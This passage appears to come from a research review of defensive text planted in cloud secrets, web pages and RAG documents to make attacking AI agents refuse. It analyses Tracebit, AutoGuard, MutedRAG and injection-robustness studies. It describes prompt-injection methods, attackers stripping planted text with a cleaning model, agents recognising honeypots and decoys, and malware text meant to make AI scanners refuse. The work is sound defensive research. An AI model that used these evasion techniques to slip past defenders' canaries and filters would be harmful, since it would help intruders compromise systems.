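The opposite also happens. In the personal-data task, with the handwritten prompt injection in place, GPT-5.1 had a 100% refusal rate and a 20% attack success rate on the role-play prompts. If both rates describe the same runs, a fifth of them count as both a refusal and a success. An agent could, for example, hand over some of the addresses and then decline to continue. Lee and colleagues knew of this problem and told the model that judged candidates during the search to accept a defence as successful only if the agent both refused and failed to reach its goal. The published rates can't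 follow that rule strictly, because in several places they add up to more than 100%.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the model's safety training caused the refusals. AutoGuard's text for the personal-data task includes a refusal sentence and an instruction to reply with it. The judging model checked for explicit statements of refusal, so an agent that was only following the planted instruction would count as refusing.

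Defenders should therefore look at attack success first, because it measures what they want to prevent. Refusals are still useful evidence about the cause, especially if researchers can check what prompted them.

### Tests on newer models

In the current version of their paper, Lee and colleagues test AutoGuard on models they did not use to develop it: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and one modified model. They also expand the attacks to eight tasks and 550 prompts, although these come from only 55 underlying requests, each disguised in ten ways. They run each prompt once per setting to save money.

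This version measures whether the agent halts and leaves out whether it reached its goal. Each run falls into one of four groups: the agent refuses before it sees the text, halts as soon as it sees it, halts later, or never halts. The main figure is the share of immediate halts among runs that had not already ended in a refusal. If 60 of 100 agents refuse before they see the text and 20 of the other 40 halt as soon as they see it, the figure is 50%.

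Leaving out the early refusals makes a big difference to the results for some models. GPT-5.2 stopped on about 62% of the prompts when they contained no planted text, so counting every stop would make even a useless text look effective.

By this measure, AutoGuard halted 47.1% of the remaining runs on average, and a handwritten prompt injection halted 46.3%. For ordinary text-only agents, the injection did better, halting 62.9% against AutoGuard's 56.8%. In February, a handwritten injection had barely reduced attack success. Lee and colleagues changed the models, tasks and harness between the two tests, so it is unclear why the injection did better the second time.

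AutoGuard's drop from 80.9% to 47.1% is also hard to interpret. The new figure counts only immediate halts, and some of the new agents were told to ignore such text. But the February text was tested on the models the researchers had used to develop it, and losing that advantage may explain part of the drop.

The current version offers better evidence about causes. Lee and colleagues checked how often agents that halted gave the planted text as the reason in their written reasoning. For AutoGuard, this ranged from 20% to 94% of halts, depending on the model and setting. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but the low end of that range is a reason not to credit the text with every halt.

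Tests of text planted in a network provide less evidence on newer models. In July, Tracebit couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the model's guardrails prevented the company from running it in the imitation account. Tracebit was also still trying to arrange reliable tests of OpenAI's models. By October, it had tested OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, but only against deceptive traps.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the July experiment by early October 2026. Schneier wrote that the method "seems to work", but he was commenting on Tracebit's figures, not a test of his own. Since the texts are public, other researchers could repeat the experiment with a harmless decoy as a control. Model fees shouldn't prevent this. Tracebit's October runs with Astra averaged $5.55 each without the added traps, so 152 runs at that price would cost less than $1,000, not counting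 the cloud account. Researchers may find it harder to get permission to use a model as an attacker, such as the exemption Anthropic gave Tracebit.

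## When the agent never reads the planted text

Planted text can sit in a cloud account for years and have no effect on the agents working there until a tool call returns it. Reading is therefore a separate condition, the factor P(R | A) in the earlier product, and it depends on what the agent decides to open.

In AWS, listing secrets and reading them take separate commands, so the DeepSeek agent had a list of 21 names before it had any of the planted text. An agent that requests all 21 values will eventually reach the text, but an agent that already knows which secret it wants can request only that value and never read the text.

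Tracebit uses this difference to reassure customers who run their own AI agents. An agent fixing a fault needs to read one specific secret, while an intruder's agent is more likely to read them all. That is reasonable, but an intruder who knows which secret they want can also miss the planted text.

### What an agent can finish first

Only two of the ten attack paths in Tracebit's imitation account by definition require reading secrets: harvesting credentials, and following a chain of roles that ends in stolen data. An agent can complete the reconnaissance path without opening any secrets. It can also overwrite the code of a small cloud program, or run commands on a virtual machine, without reading the decoy.

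The less damaging attacks also need few steps, so an agent that starts with one may finish it before reaching the planted text. With the text in place, no model's median result was above the second-lowest of the five tiers. That tier covers moving between identities or reaching specific protected data.

Even a serious attack doesn't have to involve reading the decoy. One path to administrator access is to edit a permissions policy that the agent can already change. An agent that went straight to that policy could have taken over the account without reading any secret, planted or real.

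### The earlier canary study

Before it tried refusal triggers, Tracebit measured how quickly AI agents run into decoys. In a study published around June 2026, it ran ten frontier models against a live AWS environment to find out whether canaries designed to fool people would also catch agents.

Smith reports that 95.9% of the agents that reached administrator access touched a canary before their first critical action, and the median first touch came less than two minutes into the run. The head start of about eight minutes mentioned earlier also comes from this study.

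Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, the page for a webinar on the study, mentions 951 attack runs and then says that canaries gave a warning in 95.9% of "those runs", which could mean all 951. Smith's narrower wording makes more sense, since an agent that never took a critical action can't have touched a canary before taking one.

Smith reports 951 runs for the detection result, but a footnote to another result from the same study lists 599 scored runs across ten models and four conditions. The company most likely started 951 runs and scored 599 of them. In July it dropped runs that failed for unrelated reasons, and it may have done the same here. But Smith doesn't explain the gap, so the two results may rest on different sets of runs. If the company did drop 352 runs (37% of the total), this probably had little effect on the 95.9% figure, because a run that crashed early would seldom have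 reached administrator access.

The result means that about one in 24 of the agents that became administrator took a critical action before touching any canary, so text planted in the canaries would have come too late. The share of agents that a refusal trigger would fail to stop in time is probably higher, because an agent can touch a canary without reading any planted text. Smith describes the text-carrying canaries as secrets and stored parameters, and says that customers end up with a mix of these and ordinary canaries. An agent that touches an ordinary canary first sets off the alert and carries on.

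### What a warning does to an agent

In the same study, telling an agent that deception might be present cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%, according to Smith. Only the attacker can add this warning to the agent's prompt, and the attacker might want to if it helped the agent avoid decoys.

On these figures it would be a bad trade, since the warned agents took full control about a seventh as often. People seem to react similarly. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of attacking agents that look for decoys, cites the Tularosa study, an experiment with 130 professional red teamers. Participants who were told only that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably pick out the decoys.

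A vague warning gives an attacker a reason to distrust everything, including the real targets. Smith reports only the fall in compromise, so it isn't clear whether the warned agents avoided canaries or just did less overall. If 352 runs went unscored, the reasons could also matter. For example, warned agents could have given up early more often in runs that weren't counted.

An agent may leave planted text unread because it avoids all secrets, real and fake, or because it can tell the fakes from the real ones. Only the second case is a problem for the defender. In the first, the planted text has no effect, but the real secrets are safe from that agent. Tracebit's fake report, which labelled real targets as canaries, worked by causing this kind of avoidance.

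### Agents that recognise honeypots

Some evidence suggests that agents can learn to recognize honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* cites the *Rouxii* study, in which an attacking agent correctly identified 97% of honeypots when its prompt contained detection clues and 19% when it didn't. The original paper confirms both figures.

Cordeiro and colleagues built an agent in which a language model chooses the probes and fixed programs carry them out. The model then classifies each target as a honeypot, real or absent. Three reasoning models produced 1,544 attack reports on eleven network setups. The researchers compared two groups of runs that used the same models, targets and tools and differed only in the prompt. Adding clues to the prompt had the strongest effect on decoys that imitate industrial equipment, raising correct identification from 11% to 97%. The agents mistook the real service for a honeypot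 only 0.7% of the time.

That low rate of false alarms separates these agents from the ones with a vague warning, because it lets them skip the decoys and still attack real targets. The telltale signs turned up about equally often in both groups. Without the clues, the models had the evidence but mostly failed to recognize it as a sign of deception.

The 97% figure measures only how well a model applies a rule it was given, because the prompt supplied the known fingerprints and the rule for classifying a honeypot. The honeypots were Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot, three open-source programs whose flaws researchers have been publishing for years. A fake password with a plausible name doesn't imitate a network protocol, so errors in such an imitation can't expose it. For a decoy that nobody has written about, the 19% figure is probably the better guide, though it comes from a different kind of decoy.

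The agents recognised the honeypots by connecting to them and examining the replies. If a reply contains planted text, the agent may have read it before deciding that the system is a honeypot. The same is true of an agent that opens a decoy secret and only then notices something odd about the value. To avoid reading the text, the agent has to recognise the decoy before connecting to it or opening it.

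Tracebit concedes that an agent might never read the planted text. An AI system can quickly search large amounts of data for canaries that don't match their surroundings or that nobody has accessed for six months. An agent can often see details such as names and access dates without opening the item. *Say Shibboleth* also cites work by Xie and colleagues, who let attacking agents skip any host the agents suspected was a honeypot.

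Even if an agent recognises planted text too late to avoid it, that recognition may help the next agent. In an experiment in *Say Shibboleth*, the researchers planted a prompt injection that asked attacking agents to identify the model behind them. In all 21 runs analysed, the agent recognised the injection during the attack, and in 12 it later called the machine a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator, and one suggested warning other agents about the trap. The injection was not a refusal trigger, but refusal triggers are also conspicuous. Even if an agent halts without comment, its log will normally show the operator which item it opened last. The operator can then name that item in the next agent's instructions, which gives that agent a precise clue instead of a vague warning.

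How far this will go is uncertain. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published research to end up in training data. But it also argues that an effective attacker will always be open to deception, because it has to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads. This argument is good for decoys that look like everything around them, but less convincing for a decoy with a known flaw, since Rouxii explored its targets and still told nearly all of them apart.

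### The exact form of the condition

Researchers have stated the reading condition most precisely for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns each document and the user's question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It retrieves the k documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

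In this research the roles are the other way round. An attacker plants a document to make somebody else's legitimate system refuse to answer. But the logic is the same as for a decoy secret. A planted document d blocks the answer to a question Q only if both of these are true:

1. d is among the k documents that the system retrieves for Q.
2. The model refuses when it receives Q together with those k documents.

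An invented example shows how the first requirement can fail. A question about resetting a database password has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the password guide has the vector (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The similarity of the question and the guide is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question |
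|---|---|---|
| Password guide | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Database manual | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Planted text | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Canteen menu | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

If k is 2, the system retrieves the guide and the manual. The planted text ranks third, so it never reaches the model, no matter how likely the model was to refuse. Suppose the attacker adds a copy of the question to the planted text, and this moves its vector halfway towards the question, to about (0.45, 0.89). Its similarity rises to about 0.89, so it overtakes the manual and reaches the model.

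Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, built an attack called MutedRAG around these two requirements. Each planted text has one part that resembles the users' questions, so that the system retrieves it, and another that contains a harmful request, so that the model refuses. Their impact rate is the share of questions for which the system retrieves a planted text, and their inner success rate is the share of those questions that end without an answer. The overall success rate is the product of the two.

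The table gives their results for one model, Llama 2 7B, when the attacker knew how the retrieval worked and wrote each text to serve a group of similar questions. Each impact rate is the overall rate divided by the inner rate.

| Document collection | Planted text retrieved | No answer, once retrieved | No answer, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 68% | 82% | 56% |
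| MS-MARCO | 43% | 78% | 34% |

Between the first collection and the last, the overall rate fell by almost two thirds. The model's reaction to the text accounts for a small part of this. Most of it came from retrieval, because the system found the planted text for fewer than half of the MS-MARCO questions. Somebody who looked only at the 34% might conclude that the model usually tolerated the text, when in fact it usually failed to answer once it had the text. (Suo and colleagues also count replies such as "I don't know", so not all of these are safety reactions.)

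*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which the model almost always reads the planted text but the attack still often fails. Each "blocker" document starts with an exact copy of the question it is meant to block. The system retrieved these documents among its top five more than 97% of the time, but they blocked 28% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model and the setup.

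The system never retrieved a blocker for any question except the one it was written for. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the retrieval rate fell to between 59% and 79% in all but one setting, and the share of blocked questions fell to between 2% and 16%. Both rates fell because they had tuned each blocker to one exact wording.

The comparison with attacking agents isn't exact, because an agent doesn't rank secrets by a fixed formula. It may open one because of its name, because an earlier file mentioned it, or because it comes next in a list. But the defender has a harder task than the attackers in these papers, who knew the questions in advance. A defender who plants a decoy secret has to guess what an unknown intruder will look for.

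### Placing more decoys

The obvious reply is to plant the text in many places. Tracebit's *Knowledge base* argues that an autonomous agent tries every storage bucket and role rather than judging which look worthwhile, since computing is cheap and hesitation gains it nothing. Such an agent will touch the decoys "by construction".

More decoys certainly help against an agent that samples what it finds. Suppose an account has N real secrets and d decoys, and the agent opens m of them at random. The chance that it opens at least one decoy is

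1 − C(N, m) / C(N + d, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With 20 real secrets, one decoy and five openings, the chance is about 24%. With five decoys, it rises to 71%. If the agent opens everything, a single decoy is enough. If it fetches one secret whose name it already knows, the chance is zero with any number of decoys.

Recognition also limits the benefit of planting more decoys. Suppose an agent spots each decoy with probability 0.97, as Rouxii did with its clues, and opens everything else. If its mistakes are independent, it will open at least one of five decoys 14% of the time, up from 3% with one. But decoys from the same product may well share the same flaw. An agent that recognizes the flaw would skip all five, so the extra four would add very little.

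The best evidence for the reply is that every successful run in Tracebit's July test set off the canary, even though there was only one. Any run in which the agent never read the text must therefore have completed nothing. Such a run should go much as it would have without the canary, and in the account without one, only 9% of runs completed nothing. So, leaving chance aside, at least about 91% of the agents must have read the text at some point.

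Chance may explain why no success was silent. If about half of the 152 runs had the decoy, the 15% that completed a path come to roughly 11 runs. By the formula used earlier for results of zero, finding no silent successes among 11 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly a quarter. An alert at some point in the run also doesn't prove that the agent read the text before it did the damage.

Still, in both the July test and the earlier canary study, agents exploring an unfamiliar account nearly always ran into a decoy, usually early. In attacks of that kind, getting the agent to read the planted text is one of the more reliable steps in the defense. But the July agents were told to explore the account fully, which is close to telling them to find the decoy, and the instruction to be stealthy didn't keep them away from it. Neither result covers an intruder who has learned the name of the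 one secret they want from an employee, a leaked document or an earlier agent that halted.

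## When the text is filtered out, diluted or ignored

Once an agent opens the decoy, the planted text reaches the attacker's side as command output, but it can still fail. The harness may remove it before the model sees it, which lowers the delivery factor in the earlier product, P(D | A, R). If the text does reach the model, a long context may outweigh it, or the model may treat it as ordinary file content and carry on. Either outcome lowers the next factor, the chance of a safety reaction.

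### Removal before the model sees the text

Harnesses alter tool output for ordinary reasons. Some mask passwords and keys before passing a result to the model, and *Say Shibboleth* uses this to identify them. An agent that later tries to log in with the masked value reveals its harness. Tracebit puts its text in the value of a secret, so a harness that masks secrets might mask the text too, but one that looks for the usual format of a key would probably let a sentence of prose through.

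AutoGuard's hidden text can also be missed, because it works only if the agent reads the web page's code. An agent that works from screenshots sees only what a person sees. Lee and Park (2026) therefore made the text visible when they tested the browsing agent Browseruse in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, the February version of the AutoGuard paper. They suggest putting the text in the footer, where people expect legal notices.

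The researchers also tested an attacker who deliberately removes the planted text. A second language model read each page first, deleted anything that looked like a suspicious system message, and passed the rest to the agent. Attack success returned to 79% for collecting personal data and 84% for writing divisive comments. Without any planted text, the averages over five models had been 76% and 82%, so the cleaning seems to have undone the defence completely. The cleaning model also had to read the planted text and could have refused to process the page, but the success rates are too high for it to have done so often.

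Lee and Park's counter-measure disguises the site's own valuable content as an attack so that the cleaning model deletes it. Human visitors still see the normal page because their browsers restore the content. The counter-measure cut success at collecting personal data from 79% to 8%. The agent refused in only 35% of runs, so much of the protection came from the deletion of the addresses.

For divisive comments, success rose to 97%. The cleaning model deleted the whole article, and the agent wrote its comments from what it already knew about the politician. Lee and Park found that these comments had nothing to do with the news event, and argue that the attack had lost its sophistication. They have a point, but a news site that wants to keep hostile comments out still gets them. The counter-measure would also be awkward in a cloud account, where every program that uses a real password would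 first have to restore it.

### Does the cost deter attackers?

Lee and Park also argue that filtering makes attacks slower and more expensive. The attacker can't know in advance which pages carry planted text, so the second model has to read all of them. In their test, this made the agent about 3.1 times slower and raised the cost per page by 32%. In the abstract, they even call the resulting attacks "prohibitively expensive".

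The figures don't support this. An attacker cares about the cost of each success, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. The table gives that cost as a multiple of the cost of one unfiltered run, with the 32% applied to the whole run.

| Cost per successful attack | Personal data | Divisive comments |
|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Planted text, attacker doesn't filter | 56 | 4.0 |
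| Planted text, attacker filters | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Planted text and disguised content, attacker filters | 16.5 | 1.4 |

These numbers are rough because the first two rows use averages over five models (for personal data with planted text, 1.8% before rounding), while the others come from the filtering test, which may have used different models. Still, compared with a site that has no defence, each success at collecting personal data costs an attacker about 42 times as much without a filter, but only about 27% more with one. The planted text therefore gives attackers a strong reason to buy a filter, which is cheap.

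Disguising the content raises the cost of obtaining personal data to about 12 times the undefended level. Lee and Park acknowledge that an attacker could respond by recovering the content the way a browser does, at an additional cost they didn't measure.

For comparison, Tracebit's nine deceptive traps together raised the average model cost per completed objective from $1.33 to $31.10 across six models. But the company considers stopping attackers more important than raising their costs, because some "have plenty of both" time and money and can run attempts in parallel.

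The delay may help a defender more than the added cost does. Somebody collecting email addresses can process many pages at once, so a slower agent hardly matters. But an intruder in an unfamiliar network often needs the result of one command before choosing the next. Tracebit's strongest models took 14 minutes on average to reach a critical action, and at a third of the speed they would need about 43. A defender alerted by a canary could do a lot in the extra half hour. The 43-minute figure is only a guess, because part of the original 14 minutes is spent waiting for AWS, and a secret takes less time to check than a web page.

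### Dilution by a long context

A model that receives the whole planted text may still not react to it. Tracebit found that strings that work in a bare prompt mostly fail mid-attack. In the DeepSeek run, the context had reached about 41,000 tokens, so a hypothetical 100-token text would make up about 0.25 per cent of it. Nearly everything else is a record of commands and their results, so the model is likely to continue with another command.

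One remedy for dilution is a longer text. The language model that wrote AutoGuard's candidates was told to make them as long and detailed as possible, and a web page has room for that. Tracebit wanted strings short enough to fit in the places an intruder's agent searches, such as secrets, environment variables and database columns, so it couldn't make them longer to offset dilution.

AutoGuard's text worked well wherever it appeared on a page. With GPT-4o as the agent, the refusal rate stayed between 87% and 98% whether the text came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The rate was also about 97% or higher on the live sites of three university departments and three news organisations, where Lee and Park inserted the text as the agent fetched each page. These tests show that the text still works on a cluttered page, but they didn't cover agents that had already been working for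 an hour.

Research on long contexts suggests that no general rule describes how length affects safety. The *LongSafety* benchmark (2025) paired instructions with extracts of different lengths from the same documents. The share of safe answers fell steadily with length for the Llama 3.1 models. For GPT-4o, it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of other material, which in the main test was random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

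In that study the harmful content was in the operator's request, so the percentages don't carry over to planted text, but two findings are still useful. First, most refusals came at the start, and only a small share came after the agent had begun the task. A refusal trigger depends on these late refusals, because it has to stop an agent that has already agreed to the work. Second, the agents became less competent as the context grew. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had halved. Newer models may cope better, but an attacker can't count on a very long context to bury the planted text without also hurting the attack.

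Hadeliya and colleagues also found that performance held up better when the padding came before the task than when it came after. If planted text behaves the same way, it is most likely to work when the agent first reads it, while it is the newest text in the context, and less likely to work as each further command adds more text after it.

### Encoded text

Some of the strings Tracebit planted would alarm an employee who came across them, so the company tried writing them in base64, a standard way of representing any data with 64 ordinary characters. Anyone who recognises base64 can decode it without a key. In early tests, models that easily recognise and decode it still reacted to the strings in about 90% of cases.

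A filter that only looked for forbidden words in the input would find none in the encoded string. When the encoded string worked, either the model worked out the meaning and refused, or a filter decoded the string or caught the decoded words in the model's output. An encoded string also looks more like a real secret, so a cleaning model that searches for suspicious messages might leave it alone. Nobody appears to have tested that. Tracebit doesn't give the number of runs behind the 90% or a breakdown by model.

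### Protection for honest agents also protects hostile ones

A model may also understand the text and correctly see no reason to act on it. Developers are trying to make models do this. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models against prompt injection, says an agent should follow instructions only from trusted inputs while still using untrusted inputs as context.

An agent working for an honest user treats the user's request as trusted and whatever its tools bring back as untrusted. When an intruder runs the agent, the intruder's prompt is the trusted input, and the defender's text is untrusted input that the agent should disregard. A developer can't easily give this protection against untrusted text to honest users and withhold it from intruders, because the model would have to distinguish between them.

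The training is getting better. *SecPO* predicts how an ideal model would respond to an input that contains an injection, and trains the real model to respond the same way. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, the best-defended earlier model. Some models now resist the standard tests without added defences. *RAISED* (2026), another paper on training against injection, reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, had low attack success rates on two common benchmarks before the researchers defended it.

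A model that resists an injection usually keeps working. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models with 41,824 attack runs, explicit refusals were rare. This is good behaviour in an agent doing legitimate work, because a stray paragraph in an email shouldn't end the job. Olejnik, a security researcher, warns developers about text that can stop an AI system from checking a document. He advises them to filter input before assembling the prompt, and to isolate tasks so that one refusal can't suppress a whole batch. Following this advice also makes an agent harder to stop with planted text.

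### Separating the planner from the reader

Some designs don't depend on the model's judgement. In one, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes out the steps in advance. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns only what the plan asks for, such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software then carries that value to the next step. CaMeL uses a similar design. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the defences based on systems security.

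Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice from a supplier already on file. The plan is to find the invoice, read the amount and pay that supplier. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the invoice to send the money elsewhere, the model that reads it may report the wrong amount, but it can't change who gets paid.

An intruder's agent built like this would be much harder to stop with a refusal trigger. If the reading model refused, or a provider blocked its call, the plan would lack one value. Because the planted text would never enter the planner's context, it couldn't cause the repeated refusals that normally prevent a stopped agent from resuming.

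The design is poorly suited to attacks, though, because an intruder in an unfamiliar network can't write the plan in advance. Each step depends on what the last one found. The more of the reader's findings the planner receives, the weaker the separation between them becomes. Neither Tracebit nor Lee and Park tested this kind of agent, so how well it would attack is unknown.

Weaker versions are easier to build but protect less. *Spotlighting*, for example, changes how untrusted text appears in the context so that the model can identify its source. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that marking the text's source doesn't isolate the text. The survey also finds that training models to rank trusted instructions above other text reduces the risk of injection but doesn't eliminate it.

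### Frontier models remain open to injection

Defensive planted text would soon stop working if models had really learned to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. By autumn 2026, some results suggested they had. Fixed injections had stopped working on frontier models, and Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that injections from a public competition between human testers succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

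In November, the same researchers showed that the problem isn't solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent works through a harmless task and the last tool result contains text from an attacker. An attack succeeded if the text made the agent call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. The researchers chose harmless tool calls because a model might refuse a harmful one for reasons other than resisting injection.

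In each scenario, 16 AI agents in eight teams of two searched for a text that worked. They saw the model's response to each attempt, shared notes, and had up to 320 attempts between them. Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66% of scenarios. Three Gemini Flash models did so in 1% to 10%, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models, so these figures are for the models alone.

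This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, but less than it seems, because a defender plants a text once, without knowing the attacker's model or task, and doesn't see the reply. On Gemini 4 Argon, attacks succeeded in no more than 13 of the 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts, so the strongest attacker's first attempt can't have worked more than 13% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same reasoning gives a limit of 99%, which is too high to show how often a first attempt works. Getting an agent to stop may also be easier or harder than making it call a particular tool.

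A defender could run the same kind of search in advance and plant the resulting text. But the search fitted each text to one scenario, and the strongest attacker did well partly by making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. A defender who doesn't know the intruder's task can't easily do that. Shafran and colleagues similarly found that their blocking documents lost most of their effect when the question changed.

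The results may be most useful against intruders who run downloadable models. All three open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested gave way in 99% of scenarios, although the Qwen result in *RAISED* suggests that not every open model is so easy to steer. *INFUSE* found that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model robust.

### What has to react to the text

How much injection resistance matters depends on what the planted text requires of the model. An instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. The handwritten injection in the February AutoGuard tests, a fake system message instructing the model to reply with a refusal, raised the refusal rate only from 13.2% to 20.9%. Lee and Park conclude from the effect of AutoGuard's own text on a modified model that the text works partly as an instruction and doesn't rely only on safety training.

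Other texts ask for something forbidden. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* relays a description of Tracebit's strings as orders to do what the model's guardrails prohibit. The model doesn't have to obey such an order, but it must treat it as a request before it can refuse. A model that accepts requests only from its operator has no request to refuse, though the topic alone might still trigger a refusal.

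A text is more likely to keep working if it gives the agent a reason to think its task is illegitimate. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues stopped the model with an office note that forbade penetration testing on the machine, which was information relevant to its work. A model with perfect resistance to injection could still be stopped this way, because the aim stated in *SecPO* is for models to keep using untrusted text as context. But the model has to believe the note, and an intruder can give it a false authorisation beforehand.

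A provider filter only has to recognise the content, whether or not the model obeys it, takes up a request in it or believes it. Training the model to ignore strangers therefore doesn't affect the filter. Removing the text still defeats it, since a provider can check only what the harness sends. Filters can also miss text that does reach them. *INFUSE* found that safety classifiers designed for chat did poorly on text embedded in an agent's surroundings, though those texts were attempts to hijack agents, while Tracebit chose its strings because they set off a reaction.

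Tracebit's July scores don't record what ended each run, so they can't show how much of the drop in attack success would remain against a model that had learned to ignore the text.

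## How the reaction varies with provider, policy and prompt

The same planted text can end an attack on one service and do nothing on another, even if both models receive all of it. The chance of a safety reaction, P(S | A, R, D), depends on which company serves the model, what that company currently blocks, and what the attacker has told the agent about its task, as well as the text itself.

### One malware file, several services

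The simplest comparison comes from the security company JFrog. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a file from the Shai-Hulud malware campaign that opened with a plain English passage made to look like classified documents about weapon systems. Below it was a large block of scrambled code that would run as soon as somebody installed the package. Many development teams ask a language model to check packages like this one. The malware's author only needed the model to refuse before it reported the code, and didn't try to persuade it that the file was safe.

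JFrog gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: in a chatbot, over the API (the interface programs use to call a model), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine. Claude blocked the request in every mode. Gemini blocked it over the API, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and pointed out the planted passage and the scrambled code.

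Cohen reports that the blocked replies had often started well. Some had already identified the suspicious code, and even the planted passage, before a refusal replaced the entire reply. He concludes that the result depended on whether a guardrail sat in front of the analysis, not on which model was smarter.

The first half of that conclusion goes a little too far. ChatGPT has safeguards too, so they probably let this passage through. A defender may therefore find that a service that ignores one text still reacts to another. For example, DeepSeek processed JFrog's weapons passage without trouble, but Tracebit stopped DeepSeek V4 Pro with a political text. JFrog and Tracebit may have used different versions of the model.

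JFrog's test was small and informal. Cohen doesn't say how many times his team tried each setup, and he expects the results to shift as companies adjust their guardrails. The models were also examining a file for an honest user rather than breaking into a network.

A larger test found a similar spread. Lee and colleagues planted a legal notice citing real computer-crime laws in web pages that malicious agents were reading. Among runs that had not already ended in a refusal, the notice immediately halted ordinary text-only agents 73% of the time on GPT-5.2, 28% on Grok 4.3 and 3% on Gemma 4. Averaged over all four kinds of text they tried, GPT-5.2 halted about five times as often as Gemma 4.

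### Biology for some models, politics for others

Tracebit chose its topics to suit the model. It reached Opus 4.8 directly through Anthropic and the other four models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

| Model | Topic of the text | What Tracebit measured | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Dangerous biology | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
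| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dangerous biology | At least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Chinese politics | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese politics | At least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Chinese politics | At least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

The companies concerned have their own reasons to restrict each topic. Western developers worry that their models could help make a biological weapon. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* lists dangerous laboratory methods among the subjects that the company's safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies) can block. Chinese companies operate under state censorship, so they have reason to block political subjects that a Western service would discuss freely.

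Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, studied this kind of political refusal in seven models. They took prompts that are sensitive in China, rewrote them for other countries and compared the answers. In their example, Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France. The original prompts came from a collection by the company Promptfoo, which Tracebit also recommends as a source of ideas for planted text.

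Yadav and colleagues explain that developers can build such a restriction into a model by filtering its training material or training it to decline. They can also add restrictive instructions or a separate guard when the model runs. Tracebit reports stopping Chinese models "accessed through Chinese providers", so its figures don't show how the same models would react on another company's servers.

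Tracebit's paper does not show that biology texts have to be paired with Western models and political texts with Chinese ones, because it gives no figures for the reverse pairings. The texts also differed in more than topic. The political texts were in Chinese, and many texts on both topics carried prompt-injection wording that Tracebit varied by model. A full test would try every text on every model.

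Still, the results mean that a text's average effect depends on what attackers use. If a share wᵢ of attacks goes through service i, and the text sets off a reaction there with probability sᵢ, the overall chance is

P(S) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose a biology text stops 95% of agents on Western services and 10% on all others, and 70% of attackers use Western services. The text would stop about 70% of the agents that read it. If half of the attackers on Western services moved elsewhere, that share would fall to about 40%, even though neither the text nor any filter had changed. A defender can limit the loss by planting texts on several topics, but an agent must then read one that stops it.

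### Errors, classifier stops and written refusals

Safety reactions also reach the harness in different forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three. If a classifier intervenes, the service returns a normal response with a marker that identifies it as a refusal. If the input fails a validation check, the service returns an error. If the model itself declines, the harness receives ordinary text. DeepSeek's message about risky content looks like the second form, a validation error.

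A written refusal is the least effective of the three at ending an attack, because the model still produces the agent's next step. The model may decline to discuss the planted passage and then request the next secret in the same reply. Yadav and colleagues use a classification from earlier work in which an answer that mixes refusal and compliance is a partial refusal. The attacker's instructions can also make a written refusal less likely.

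When a request ends in an error or a classifier stop, the harness gets no usable command. The next request normally contains the same planted text, so it will probably fail too. Anthropic warns developers that refusals will continue until they reset the conversation.

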